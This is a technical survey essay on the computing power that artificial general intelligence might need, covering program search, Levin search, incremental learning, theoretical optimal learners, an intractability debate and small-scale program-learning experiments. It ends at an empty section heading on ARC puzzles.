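# How much computing power general intelligence needs, and whether clusters of ordinary machines can supply it

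## What the claim says and how computing power is counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn and do about the full range of intellectual work people do. Narrow AI, by contrast, is software for one kind of task, such as chess or medical diagnosis. Researchers have long disagreed about how much computing power AGI needs. Some think a supercomputer, a cluster of PCs or even one gaming computer already has enough, and that only the right software is missing. Others expect AGI to need far more, at least while it is learning.

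### Running, training and discovering

The claim that ordinary hardware is enough can mean three things. The weakest version is that a finished system, copied onto retail machines, will run at about human speed. A stronger version adds training, the process that takes a known design from its blank starting state to competence. The strongest also covers discovery, meaning all the experiments by which researchers find a design that works. A group that discovered a working design on its own PCs would have trained and run at least one system on them, so success at discovery would settle the other two questions. Success at running a system would not show that the same hardware could train one or discover its design.

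In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimates the hardware needed to run human-level AGI. He gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run it at human speed, and 85% odds that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates assume that people already know how to build the system and have had about three years to make the algorithm efficient.

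Byrnes is less sure about training. Raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, put the same ratio for AI at perhaps several hundred million, which Byrnes takes to be an extrapolation from language models. Twenty PCs that can each run an AGI could train one in a year if the ratio is 20 and the work divides evenly among them, but they could not if the ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap.

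How much computing it takes to discover an intelligent program is a separate question. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2008) thought that computers might already match the brain's computing power, or soon would. He still called it hopeless to find an intelligent program by simulating evolution, because evolution ran through some 10⁴⁴ creatures, each of which dealt with the real world individually. He proposed that people guide the search, since they can say why they use a concept even when they cannot write the code behind it. Byrnes thinks a startup or a university group could plausibly find the key algorithm, because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones. This is compatible with Baum's point, which is about blind search.

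### Learning as a search for programs

Several of the AGI researchers of the 2000s pictured learning as a search for a computer program that fits the learner's examples or reaches its goal. This is usually called program learning. Suppose the learner must find a function that turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9. It has the input x, the whole numbers, and the operations plus, minus and times, and it tries short formulas first. The formula x + 2 gives 4 for the first example but 5 for the second, so it fails. The formula x + x also fails, because it gives 4 and 6. The learner then tries x × x, which gives 4 and 9 and so fits both examples.

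The formula 5 × x − 6 also fits the examples, but it gives a different result from x × x for all other numbers (for 4, it gives 14 instead of 16). Because the examples alone cannot distinguish the two formulas, a program learner must rank the candidates before testing any. The ranking usually favours short programs, which here puts x × x first. Levin search, which tries all programs, uses this kind of ranking to decide how much time to give each one.

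Looks and Goertzel (2009), in *Program Representation for General Intelligence*, gave four reasons for a learner to store what it knows as programs rather than as a table or a set of numerical weights. Programs are unambiguous, unlike English sentences. They are compact, since x × x can replace an endless table of squares. They can call one another and rearrange the results. They also break down into subprograms, so a learner that can already square a number can reuse that program to compute the area of a circle. Looks and Goertzel thought recurrent neural networks, which can also represent procedures, were opaque and inefficient. Baum went further and defined understanding a domain as being able to rapidly produce programs for new problems that arise there.

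The problem is how much computation the search needs. A toy language with ten symbols allows 10²⁰ strings of twenty symbols, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need some 3,000 years to test them all. Looks and Goertzel describe features of programs that make the search harder. Many programs that look different do the same thing (x + x and 2 × x), so a naive search keeps testing duplicates. Programs that look nearly alike can behave very differently. Changing one symbol turns x + x into x × x, so looking similar to the correct program is a poor sign that a candidate is nearly right. Programs also have no natural maximum length, and some run for far longer than others. Looks and Goertzel note that heuristic searches through programs sometimes do no better than random sampling.

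Looks and Goertzel proposed rewriting programs into standard forms that remove duplicates and keep programs with similar behaviour close together. They point out that the choice of form would hardly matter with unlimited computing power. A better representation or a better ranking reduces the computation that program learning needs, but whether it can do so enough for modest hardware to suffice is an open question. Looks and Goertzel offered only what they called weak evidence that their own forms would help, which was that many of them had proved useful on narrow problems.

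### Where the claim comes from

The idea that software is the bottleneck is older than the AGI projects of the 2000s. Alan Turing in 1950, and John McCarthy and his colleagues in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, thought programming was a bigger obstacle than the capacity of machines. Voss (2002) wrote in *Essentials of general intelligence* that, given the right design, existing technology was "adequate for engineering practical AGI systems". He was already working on a prototype, though he said his essay dealt mainly with roughly animal-level ability and left language and abstract thought for later. His design did not rely on program learning, and kept everything in one adaptive network instead of encoding learned skills as programs. The belief that modest hardware is enough often went with a belief in program learning, but neither requires the other.

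*The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) reports a much bolder version of the claim from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He conjectured that a human-level system could probably run on a 1 megahertz PC, about the speed of a 1980 home computer, if one knew the right design. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* attributes a milder view to him, that present processing power is adequate, and takes his figure to be a top-end PC of the time. Both reports are second-hand, and the two machines differ greatly in processing power.

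Goertzel and Pennachin did not go as far as Minsky. They thought the design mattered most, but that computing was "just now reaching the point where advanced AGI software becomes possible". In comparing AGI with narrow AI, they also wrote that AGI's demands on computing resources will not be small. They planned to run their system, Novamente, on a network of commodity PCs. Clusters of machines would analyse data separately, and another process would reconcile their conclusions in a central database. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* describes a later stage of the project as software for a distributed network of Linux machines, with learned procedures stored as programs. Goertzel's *CogPrime Overview* (2012) gives the successor design the goal of achieving the most useful general intelligence possible on "available computer hardware".

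Phrases like these don't specify the size of the machine, since a network of commodity PCs can have ten members or ten thousand. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, 2013) likewise presents its case for human-level intelligence as a qualitative argument. A post to an AGI mailing list, *WHAT SORT OF HARDWARE $33K AND $850K BUYS TODAY FOR USE IN AGI*, comes closer to a specification. It estimates that 24 linked servers could, on optimistic assumptions, exchange about 200 million short messages a second, roughly a twentieth of the rate at which they could make random changes to their own memory.

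The roboticist Hans Moravec disagreed that hardware had stopped mattering. In an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable". His reason was partly economic, since nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to develop one artificial human when real humans were so cheap. On this view, a sufficient machine might exist for years before AI researchers got enough time on one to learn how to use it. His argument is about the computing power needed to discover how to build general intelligence, so a claim about the power needed to run it doesn't answer him.

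Much later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, revived something close to Minsky's position. He guessed that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent thought onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that people might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written justification for this. He also relays the objection that a few operations on every pixel of a live video feed would exceed the 286's clock speed. Even if Yudkowsky is right, a limit that people might approach in a thousand years is no guide to how much computing power the first working systems will need.

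### Units and classes of hardware

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike. Running a system at human speed requires a certain number of FLOP/s. Training and discovery require a total number of FLOP, which a slow machine can also reach given enough time. Older estimates are often given in instructions instead. Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), equals 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but an instruction is only roughly comparable to a FLOP.

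Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can fetch from its memory. The Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and fetches 10¹² bytes per second, so it has to do about 83 operations on each byte it fetches to keep the whole processor busy. Advertised speeds also assume work that suits the processor. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the card reaches its peak only when it multiplies dense matrices (large grids of numbers with few zeros), whereas the signalling in a brain is sparse.

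The table compares the main classes of hardware. Its last column shows how long each would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a round number chosen only to show the spread. The desktop figure assumes eight cores at four billion cycles a second, with 32 operations per cycle. To approximate the largest data centres of 2026, the table assumes a million chips, each with the speed that the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, gives for graphics processors of about 2022. That speed counts low-precision operations, which are easier than those in the RTX 4090 figure, and newer chips are faster, so the last row is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

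| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor | about 10¹² | about 10¹¹ | 32,000 years |
| One RTX 4090 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 10¹² | 380 years |
| A thousand RTX 4090s | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ in total | 140 days |
| Data centre with a million AI chips | about 10²¹ | about 10¹⁸ in total | 17 minutes |

A commodity cluster consists of a thousand cards joined by ordinary networking. The totals in its row overstate its usable computing power because they leave out the time cards sit idle until data arrives from other cards. Forecasts can shift by decades depending on whether they assume commodity computers or supercomputers. Grace (2015) cites projections by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for one particular brain model in 2019 with a supercomputer and in 2042 with commodity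 computers.

### What counts as human-level

Estimates also differ because they are for different achievements. Voss judges general intelligence by the ability to acquire skills, however few the system starts with, and places it on a continuum from hard-wired responses through dogs to people. Goertzel lists several possible tests of human-level AGI, including passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test), graduating from an online university, and writing and publishing original science based on its own reading, which is the hardest to fake. He also defines general intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments "using limited resources". Hardware is therefore part of the definition, and if two systems can do the same things, the one that uses fewer resources counts as more intelligent.

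Byrnes sets his bar at a system that can invent new science and technology as capably as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science and game theory. He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on the computing power this requires. On the prediction site Metaculus, 108 forecasters gave a much higher median, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for a test that Byrnes considers much easier, measured five years after a system first passes it. Byrnes guesses that a huge language model might pass the easier test by brute force, while matching von Neumann would require new ideas that might also reduce the computing power needed to run the system. If he is right, a hardware estimate for one level of ability cannot simply be scaled up or down to give the estimate for another.

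### Why the answer matters

Byrnes cares about the question mainly because it affects whether AGI can be controlled. Governments could plausibly monitor AGI if it ran only on thousands of high-end chips in one place, but hardly if it ran on a gaming PC. By his count, people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly, it seems, for use at home. The answer also affects how suddenly AGI could spread, because once a method is known, anyone with enough chips can use it at once. Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have argued that it is safer to develop AGI early, before more chips accumulate. Byrnes replies that if one gaming PC is enough, large numbers of people already have the chips they need. Even if large, responsible owners of computing power always had the smarter systems, he doubts that they would use them to protect everyone else. He also thinks that whether an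 AGI can cause a pandemic depends on what it can do, whatever larger systems exist elsewhere. He doesn't expect expensive training to keep AGI in few hands for long, because he thinks copies of a trained system will leak sooner or later, and adapting a copy takes far less computing than making the original.

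## What the theory of program search implies about cost

Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives each candidate program a limited share of the running time. A learner that instead ran each candidate to the end before starting the next would soon get stuck, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all in advance. Levin search also makes it easy to calculate how much computation program learning takes.

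### Levin search step by step

The search needs a guiding distribution, which is a probability for each candidate program before any testing. In the simplest case a program is a string of bits, and its prior probability is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 3-bit program then has a probability of 1/8, and a program of n bits has 2⁻ⁿ. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, describes the procedure, which goes as follows:

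1. Set a time limit for the whole round, say one second.
2. Give every candidate a share of that time equal to its prior probability. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of a second.
3. Run each candidate until it finishes or its share runs out, and test any output.
4. If no candidate has solved the problem, double the limit and repeat.

A program that never stops wastes only its own share of the time. *Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) presents a version built for desktop computers that also sets a minimum running time. It skips any program whose share is below that minimum, so each round tries a finite number of programs.

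Suppose the solution takes time t to run and has prior probability p. Its share of the time is large enough once the limit reaches t/p, which Özkural calls the conceptual jump size. Each round has twice the limit of the one before, so all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one. Özkural puts the total at no more than twice t/p. Strictly, the doubling can carry the limit to almost twice t/p before the solution gets enough time, so the safe bound is four times t/p, but the difference is small compared with the numbers that follow.

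With coin-toss probabilities, t/p equals t × 2ⁿ, so each extra bit of program length doubles this value. If the solution runs for a millisecond, its conceptual jump size is 17 minutes at 20 bits, 12 days at 30 bits, and 35 years at 40 bits. Özkural gives the example of a 400-bit solution, about as much information as fifty characters of plain text. Finding it would take on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) times the solution's running time, which he calls impossible in the observed universe.

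An ideal learner could get by on a modest number of examples, but it would need an impossible amount of time to find the right program. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of mathematical AI, proposed an ideal method of prediction that keeps every program consistent with the data and weights each by its prior probability. If the shortest program that describes the process behind the data is n bits long, the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × n, however long the data goes on. For 400 bits the total is about 139, so the method would be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 14,000 predictions on average.

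### How little more hardware helps

A thousand machines do about 2¹⁰ times the work of one, so they extend a blind search by only ten bits. The largest data centres of 2026 perform roughly 12 million times as many FLOP/s as a single RTX 4090, which adds 23 or 24 bits, or three characters of text. If testing a candidate takes a thousand operations, one card working at peak speed for a year could find solutions of about 60 bits, and the data centre could find solutions of about 84. Both fall far short of 400 bits. Blind search is therefore as hopeless on a data centre as on a cluster of PCs, and this calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

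Quantum computers would not change this much. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two quantum algorithms that approximate Solomonoff's method. One gives a quadratic speed-up, which reduces the running time to roughly its square root. The same saving on Özkural's example would still leave 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The other is exponentially faster but gives a cruder approximation. The probabilities involved are often so small that the error can exceed the result unless the computer repeats the calculation many times.

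Levin search can use any guiding distribution, not just coin-toss probabilities. The search time is always about t/p, so a distribution that gives the solution a higher p shortens the search. If some distribution gives the 400-bit solution a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the search takes about 2⁴⁰ times the solution's running time, however long the program is. Modest hardware can therefore train an AGI by program learning only if some guiding distribution makes the necessary programs fairly probable, and if someone can find that distribution with a reasonable amount of computation.

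Designers already supply part of the distribution by choosing a programming language. Özkural used Scheme, a high-level language with a standard library of ready-made functions, because a learner without them would take a long time to reinvent them. A grammar gives each rule of the language a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate it. A program that takes ten choices, each with probability one half, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, even if it is hundreds of bits long when written out. Özkural thinks a high-level language already contains much intelligence, which his system exploits.

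Looks and Goertzel think complex programs will need stronger help, namely assumptions about which problems the learner will meet. They don't find this troubling, because human intelligence also evolved for certain kinds of environment. But they say the distribution of real-world problems is difficult to formalise, and they do not attempt it.

The search does not have to find the bits that a designer supplies, so with a good guiding distribution, training can take little compute. The designer still had to find that distribution, though, so part of the work has moved from training to discovery. The calculation puts no limit on running compute, because a program, once found, takes only its own running time t. A finished AGI would still need compute for some search, since it has to go on learning new things.

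### Incremental learning

Solomonoff addressed this with incremental learning, in which the learner improves the distribution as it goes. After solving each problem, it raises the probability of programs related to the solution, so that the next search starts from a better place. Özkural calculates that knowing one solution can halve the search time for another for each bit of information they share. A 40-bit solution that shares 25 bits with an earlier one would then take 2¹⁵ times its running time to find, instead of 2⁴⁰.

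The saving in computation can be enormous over a long sequence of problems. Suppose a learner reaches the 400-bit solution in ten steps, each of which adds 40 bits to what it already has. The whole search takes about 10 × 2⁴⁰ running times, and if each candidate takes a thousand operations, an RTX 4090 at peak speed would finish in a few minutes. This is the best theoretical case for modest hardware, but it depends on every step being small. A single step of 100 bits would take even the data centre some 40,000 years, so the largest step mostly determines the hardware the learner needs.

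Özkural's formula also describes the best case. It assumes that recalling an old solution takes no time, which he admits is unrealistic. The learner must also spend time updating the distribution after every problem, and if the updates take longer than the search time they save, incremental learning is useless. It doesn't help with unrelated problems either, because their solutions share no information.

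Özkural proposes four kinds of update in *Gigamachine*. The simplest shifts the probability of each grammar rule towards its frequency in past solutions. The new probability gives 20% weight to that frequency and 80% to the old value, so rules that no solution has used yet keep some probability. He points out that this update can store only limited information, because a grammar has a limited number of rules. A second update therefore adds whole solutions to a library that later programs can call. The other two look for general programming patterns and for fragments that recur in many solutions.

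Stored solutions become harder to find as the library grows. Özkural's system gives the newest solution half of the probability reserved for calling stored solutions, and all the older ones share the other half. A solution's share halves each time the learner adds another, so after ten more problems it has fallen from 1/2 to 1/2048, and selecting it takes eleven bits. Equal shares would not solve the problem for a large library. With 100,000 stored solutions, selecting one would take about 17 bits, and a program that made three such calls would need about 50 bits for those selections alone. A learner with a large library therefore needs a good way to guess which solutions apply to a new problem.

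Özkural found large speed-ups on toy problems and came to regard incremental learning as a requirement for any general AI. Solomonoff had advised him that showing incremental learning on a sequence of simple problems mattered more than solving one difficult problem. Nobody knows whether small steps can lead from such problems to human-level ability. Özkural concedes that an intelligent system needs much information to get started, as the human brain gets from its genes, but he does not rule out a fairly compact design.

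### Optimal learners and their constant factors

AI theorists have also designed learners that are provably optimal in one sense or another, but most of these proofs ignore constant factors, so an optimal learner may still need far too much computing power. The proofs compare how running times grow as problems get larger, and by that standard a method that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps is as good as one that takes n steps. Levin search is optimal in this sense because the factor 1/p doesn't depend on the size of the input to the solution program, but in the 400-bit example that factor is 2⁴⁰⁰.

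The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, extends Levin search to a sequence of problems. It divides its time between programs that build on earlier solutions and programs that start from scratch. Its search time stays within a small constant factor of t/p, where t is the solution's running time and p is its probability given the code stored so far. The constant factor matters little, but the guarantee holds however small p is, so the search may still take too long on a real machine.

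Marcus Hutter, another AI theorist, devised an algorithm that is nearly as fast as the fastest provably correct program for any well-defined problem. As Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines*, the algorithm goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time. It spends most of its time running the program with the best time bound proven so far. Its running time is that of the fastest provable program multiplied by a factor slightly above one, plus a fixed amount that depends on the problem but not on the input. Schmidhuber warns that this fixed amount may be enormous, and he puts the slowdowns left out of such optimality proofs at typically more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

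Hutter also defined AIXI, an ideal agent that in effect simulates every program consistent with its observations. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a restricted version called AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Looks and Goertzel cite Hutter's result that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits. Before it acts, AIXItl examines every proof up to length L, which takes time on the order of L × 2ᴸ. Then, for each decision, it runs up to 2ˡ programs and follows the one with the highest proven estimate of its own future reward. With l set at 400, one decision could take 2⁴⁰⁰ × t steps, so AIXItl would be far too slow to run, as well as to set up.

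Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to avoid such constants. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a separate program that searches for proofs about the machine's own code. When this program proves that a particular rewrite would serve the machine's goal better than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof search. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to look for better rewrites, so each change is the best available relative to the machine's goal, axioms and resources.

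A Gödel machine could in principle remove a slowdown of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Its initial proof search is a form of Levin search, so the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the program that generates the proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine cannot use an improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. Until it finds its first proof, it performs no better than the ordinary solver it started with. The theory does not predict when a PC or any other machine would find that proof.

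### Whether learning from human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that no machine learning method, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like intelligence from data on human behaviour. If they are right, neither a commodity cluster nor a data centre can train an AGI this way.

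Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method and must find a program, below some maximum size, that chooses humanly possible behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. The method needs to find such a program only with some modest probability. Both this probability and the margin over chance may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. They say the task is intractable, meaning that the resources it requires grow faster than any fixed power of n. They allow the human-like program to be fast, so their conclusion is about the compute needed to train it, not to run it.

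The proof links this task to an abstract puzzle made up of examples that each pair a string of bits with a single-bit answer. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program below a given size predicts every answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it several times on the puzzle's examples, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and see whether the best one beat chance. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

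They think the same reasoning rules out building a mind piece by piece. If a system could feasibly learn each capacity separately and then combine them, the combined procedure would be a fast method for the original task. The same reasoning would also rule out incremental learning as a route to human-like intelligence.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the step from human behaviour to the puzzle. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people, whereas the puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and the proof needs a learning method that works on all such sources. It therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of those sources. Human behaviour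 is highly structured; a record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same proof would make it intractable to learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would even make it intractable to learn to sort images into darker and brighter ones. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had an inductive bias, a built-in preference for certain patterns, that suited natural images. An inductive bias does for a neural network roughly what the guiding distribution does for Levin search. Neither approach can learn everything efficiently, but either may learn a particular kind of data well if its bias suits that data.

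Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, because real engineers have worse data and must meet a higher standard than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that these advantages make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but allowing arbitrary data may make it harder, so the result is not a true bound.

One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow algorithms whose outputs are practically impossible to learn from examples, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. People usually carry out long algorithms with pen and paper, and a record of the intermediate steps could make the algorithms much easier to learn. The training data may also include the code for the algorithm. If the data left out a secret key, a person's coded messages would certainly be unpredictable, but he does not consider that an interesting obstacle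 to human-like AI.

Language models predict what people write far better than chance, which is awkward for van Rooij and colleagues' argument. Success at any one size cannot refute a proof about growth rates, and van Rooij and colleagues expect apparent human likeness to break down under rigorous testing. But their theorem only requires a system to do slightly better than chance, and they say that existing systems fail to do even that.

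The two sides still disagree. In a later paper on mistaken ways of thinking about AI, van Rooij and Guest maintain that AI systems are "decoys" and cannot scale. Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, repeats the objection and adds another. Proofs of this kind assume that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. He argues that if producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either that assumption is false or humanity arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-like minds is intractable, but not against the narrower claim about learning from examples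 of human behaviour, since evolution had no such examples.

The objection about arbitrary data defeats the proof as it stands. To repair it, someone would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he accepts that researchers may never find a suitable inductive bias. Even a repaired proof would show only how the computation needed for learning grows with the complexity of situations. To tell whether a particular cluster was too small, someone would still have to work out how many FLOP learning takes at the level of complexity that people deal with.

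## Experiments with program learning on small machines

Özkural tested Levin search with a memory of earlier solutions, first on a desktop computer and then on a cluster. He reports search times along with the prior probabilities of the programs found, so readers can roughly estimate how long the same hardware would take to find longer programs.

### Özkural's two systems

The desktop system worked through nine functions in order. Özkural gave it a few input-output pairs for each, and it searched for a program that fitted the first pair, then the first two, and so on. It needed 25,806 trials to learn to square a number. It then found the fourth power, a more complex function, in 25,056 trials by squaring the square. The logical function nand, which is false only when both inputs are true, took 8.4 million trials. The closely related nor, which came next, took only 428,000.

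The system also became somewhat better at avoiding programs that caused errors. In one round of the search for the square function, 97% of its candidate programs caused errors. By the last function, the error rate at the same stage had fallen to 88%.

The last function was the factorial, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller positive ones (the factorial of 4 is 24). A programmer can write it in one line of Scheme. The system found a program that fitted the first four examples, the factorials of 0 to 3. It then searched for more than a day without finding one that also fitted the fifth, and Özkural stopped it. He called the problem infeasible on a desktop and concluded that both the search and the memory needed major improvements.

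Özkural (2011), in *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, moved the system to 144 processor cores at a Turkish computing centre. Their combined peak speed was about 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly what one desktop processor reaches today. This version had all four kinds of memory update, while the desktop version had only two. He ran the same six problems with the memory switched off and then on. In the table, the times for the fourth power without memory and the square with memory are each the total minus the other times.

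| Function, in order | Seconds without memory | Seconds with memory | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 16.3 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Addition | 20.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Test for zero | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Fourth power | 1,760 | 6.5 | 273 |
| Nand | 3,497 | 210 | 17 |
| Xor (true if exactly one input is true) | 1,849 | 4.2 | 438 |
| All six | 7,150 | 245 | 29 |

The 29-fold gain required the memory to grow by only 1,293 bytes, or 7.5%. Nearly all the time saved came from the last three functions. On a shorter sequence of three easier problems, memory reduced the total time only from 17 seconds to 10. Neither sequence included the factorial, which the desktop system had failed to solve, so the experiment did not test whether more cores and a better memory would have solved it.

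### Extrapolating to longer programs

Without memory, the nand program had a prior probability of about 2⁻³², so it counts as a 32-bit solution. The cluster took 3,497 seconds, just under an hour, to find it. Each further bit doubles the search time, so a solution with ten more bits and the same running time would take the cluster about 41 days, and one with twenty more would take about 116 years.

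The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The xor program had the same prior probability as the nand program, but the cluster found it in about half the time. The nand program ran for 56 steps and the xor program for 52. The four extra steps apparently put the nand program just over the time limit for one round of the search, so the system had to double the limit once more.

Memory can reduce these times greatly. When the system had already solved nand, the xor program shrank from 32.2 bits to 17.7, a saving of 14.5 bits. In theory this should have made the search about 22,000 times faster, but the measured gain was 438-fold. Much of the difference is probably fixed overhead, since even the simplest function took the cluster more than two seconds. If memory also saved 14.5 bits on a 52-bit solution, and fixed overhead were negligible, the search would take about two days instead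 of 116 years. With the same saving, a 62-bit solution would take five years. To keep every search under an hour, memory would have to supply all but 32 bits of each program, however long it was.

Six toy problems cannot show whether the savings from memory would keep up with longer programs and a larger library. Özkural chose the order of the problems, and the two largest gains came on functions clearly related to earlier ones, because the fourth power is the square applied twice and xor came straight after nand. Nand had no related function before it, and memory saved only 4.6 bits on it. The library also never held more than five earlier solutions during a search, so the system had little trouble choosing among them. Özkural expected a future system to learn from millions of small problems, and an experiment on that scale would test whether the savings hold up.

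### OOPS, MOSES and DreamCoder

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber tested OOPS on an ordinary PC with a 1.5 gigahertz processor. Its main task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, but a short program that calls itself can produce the solution for any number of disks. OOPS could build programs from about 70 instructions, and after a week it could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks.

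Schmidhuber then started OOPS on the easier task of writing a number of ones followed by the same number of twos. In about 0.3 days it found a recursive program that works for any number. About three days later it found a recursive program for the Towers of Hanoi, and it then solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole run took four days.

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions that the ones-and-twos program used, and the other seven produce the solution. Schmidhuber estimates that the search would have taken several years without the earlier program, so solving the ones-and-twos task first made the search about a thousand times faster, the same gain as using a thousand PCs.

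Schmidhuber supplied much of the information OOPS needed. He chose the training task, included an instruction for moving a disk, and raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He also calculates that if he had kept only the seven instructions the solution needs, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle within an hour, with no training task. By his figures, this would have raised the solution's probability far more than the training did. OOPS cannot invent easier tasks for itself, and he warns that working through a badly chosen sequence of training tasks can take longer than attempting the final task directly.

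Schmidhuber also calculates that OOPS, running on a computer with the mass of the Sun that worked at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute. It would still fail on problems that needed an additional 300 bits.

Moshe Looks's 2006 doctoral thesis describes MOSES, a system that evolves a population of programs, rewrites them into standard forms, and learns which features of good programs go together. In one test, the task was to write a program that guides a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. MOSES needed about 23,000 program evaluations, while standard genetic programming, which mutates and recombines programs, needed about 450,000. This roughly twentyfold gain is equivalent to between four and five bits, since each bit represents a factor of two. The test used one fixed trail, so it doesn't show how the gain changes as programs get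 longer.

DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues (2021), solves a batch of problems and then adds fragments that occur in several solutions to its library of functions. It also trains a neural network on the problems it has solved, and on others it makes up, to guess which library functions a new problem needs. The network addresses the difficulty that Özkural's memory would have with a large library.

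In one experiment, DreamCoder started from a few basic operations of the programming language Lisp and learned standard list-processing functions in about five days on 64 processors. In another, it learned to sort lists with a short program built from functions it had already learned. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same program in the original operations would take more than 10⁷² years. This is the strongest experimental evidence here that a long series of small steps can replace an infeasible search.

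However, DreamCoder learned each domain separately, from problems and basic operations that people had chosen. Finding shared fragments also became very slow as the programs grew. A later system called Stitch performs that step 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, so some of DreamCoder's hardware requirements came from an inefficient method. These results don't show whether one learner could build a useful library across the whole range of human work.

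Skaba, in *Heuristic Search in Program Space for the AGINAO Cognitive Architecture*, conjectures that a contemporary desktop has enough power for human-level AGI. His program generator produces a million candidates per second on a 12-core machine, and he planned to give it 1% of the processor's time, which leaves 10,000 per second. He estimates that there are more than 10²⁰ possible programs of up to seven lines. Generating them all at that rate would take over 300 million years, though his rules for skipping useless code reduce the number of programs by several orders of magnitude. He plans to combine small programs into larger ones instead of searching exhaustively. But he reports no learning results, so his system provides no experimental support for the conjecture.

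### Small models on the ARC puzzles

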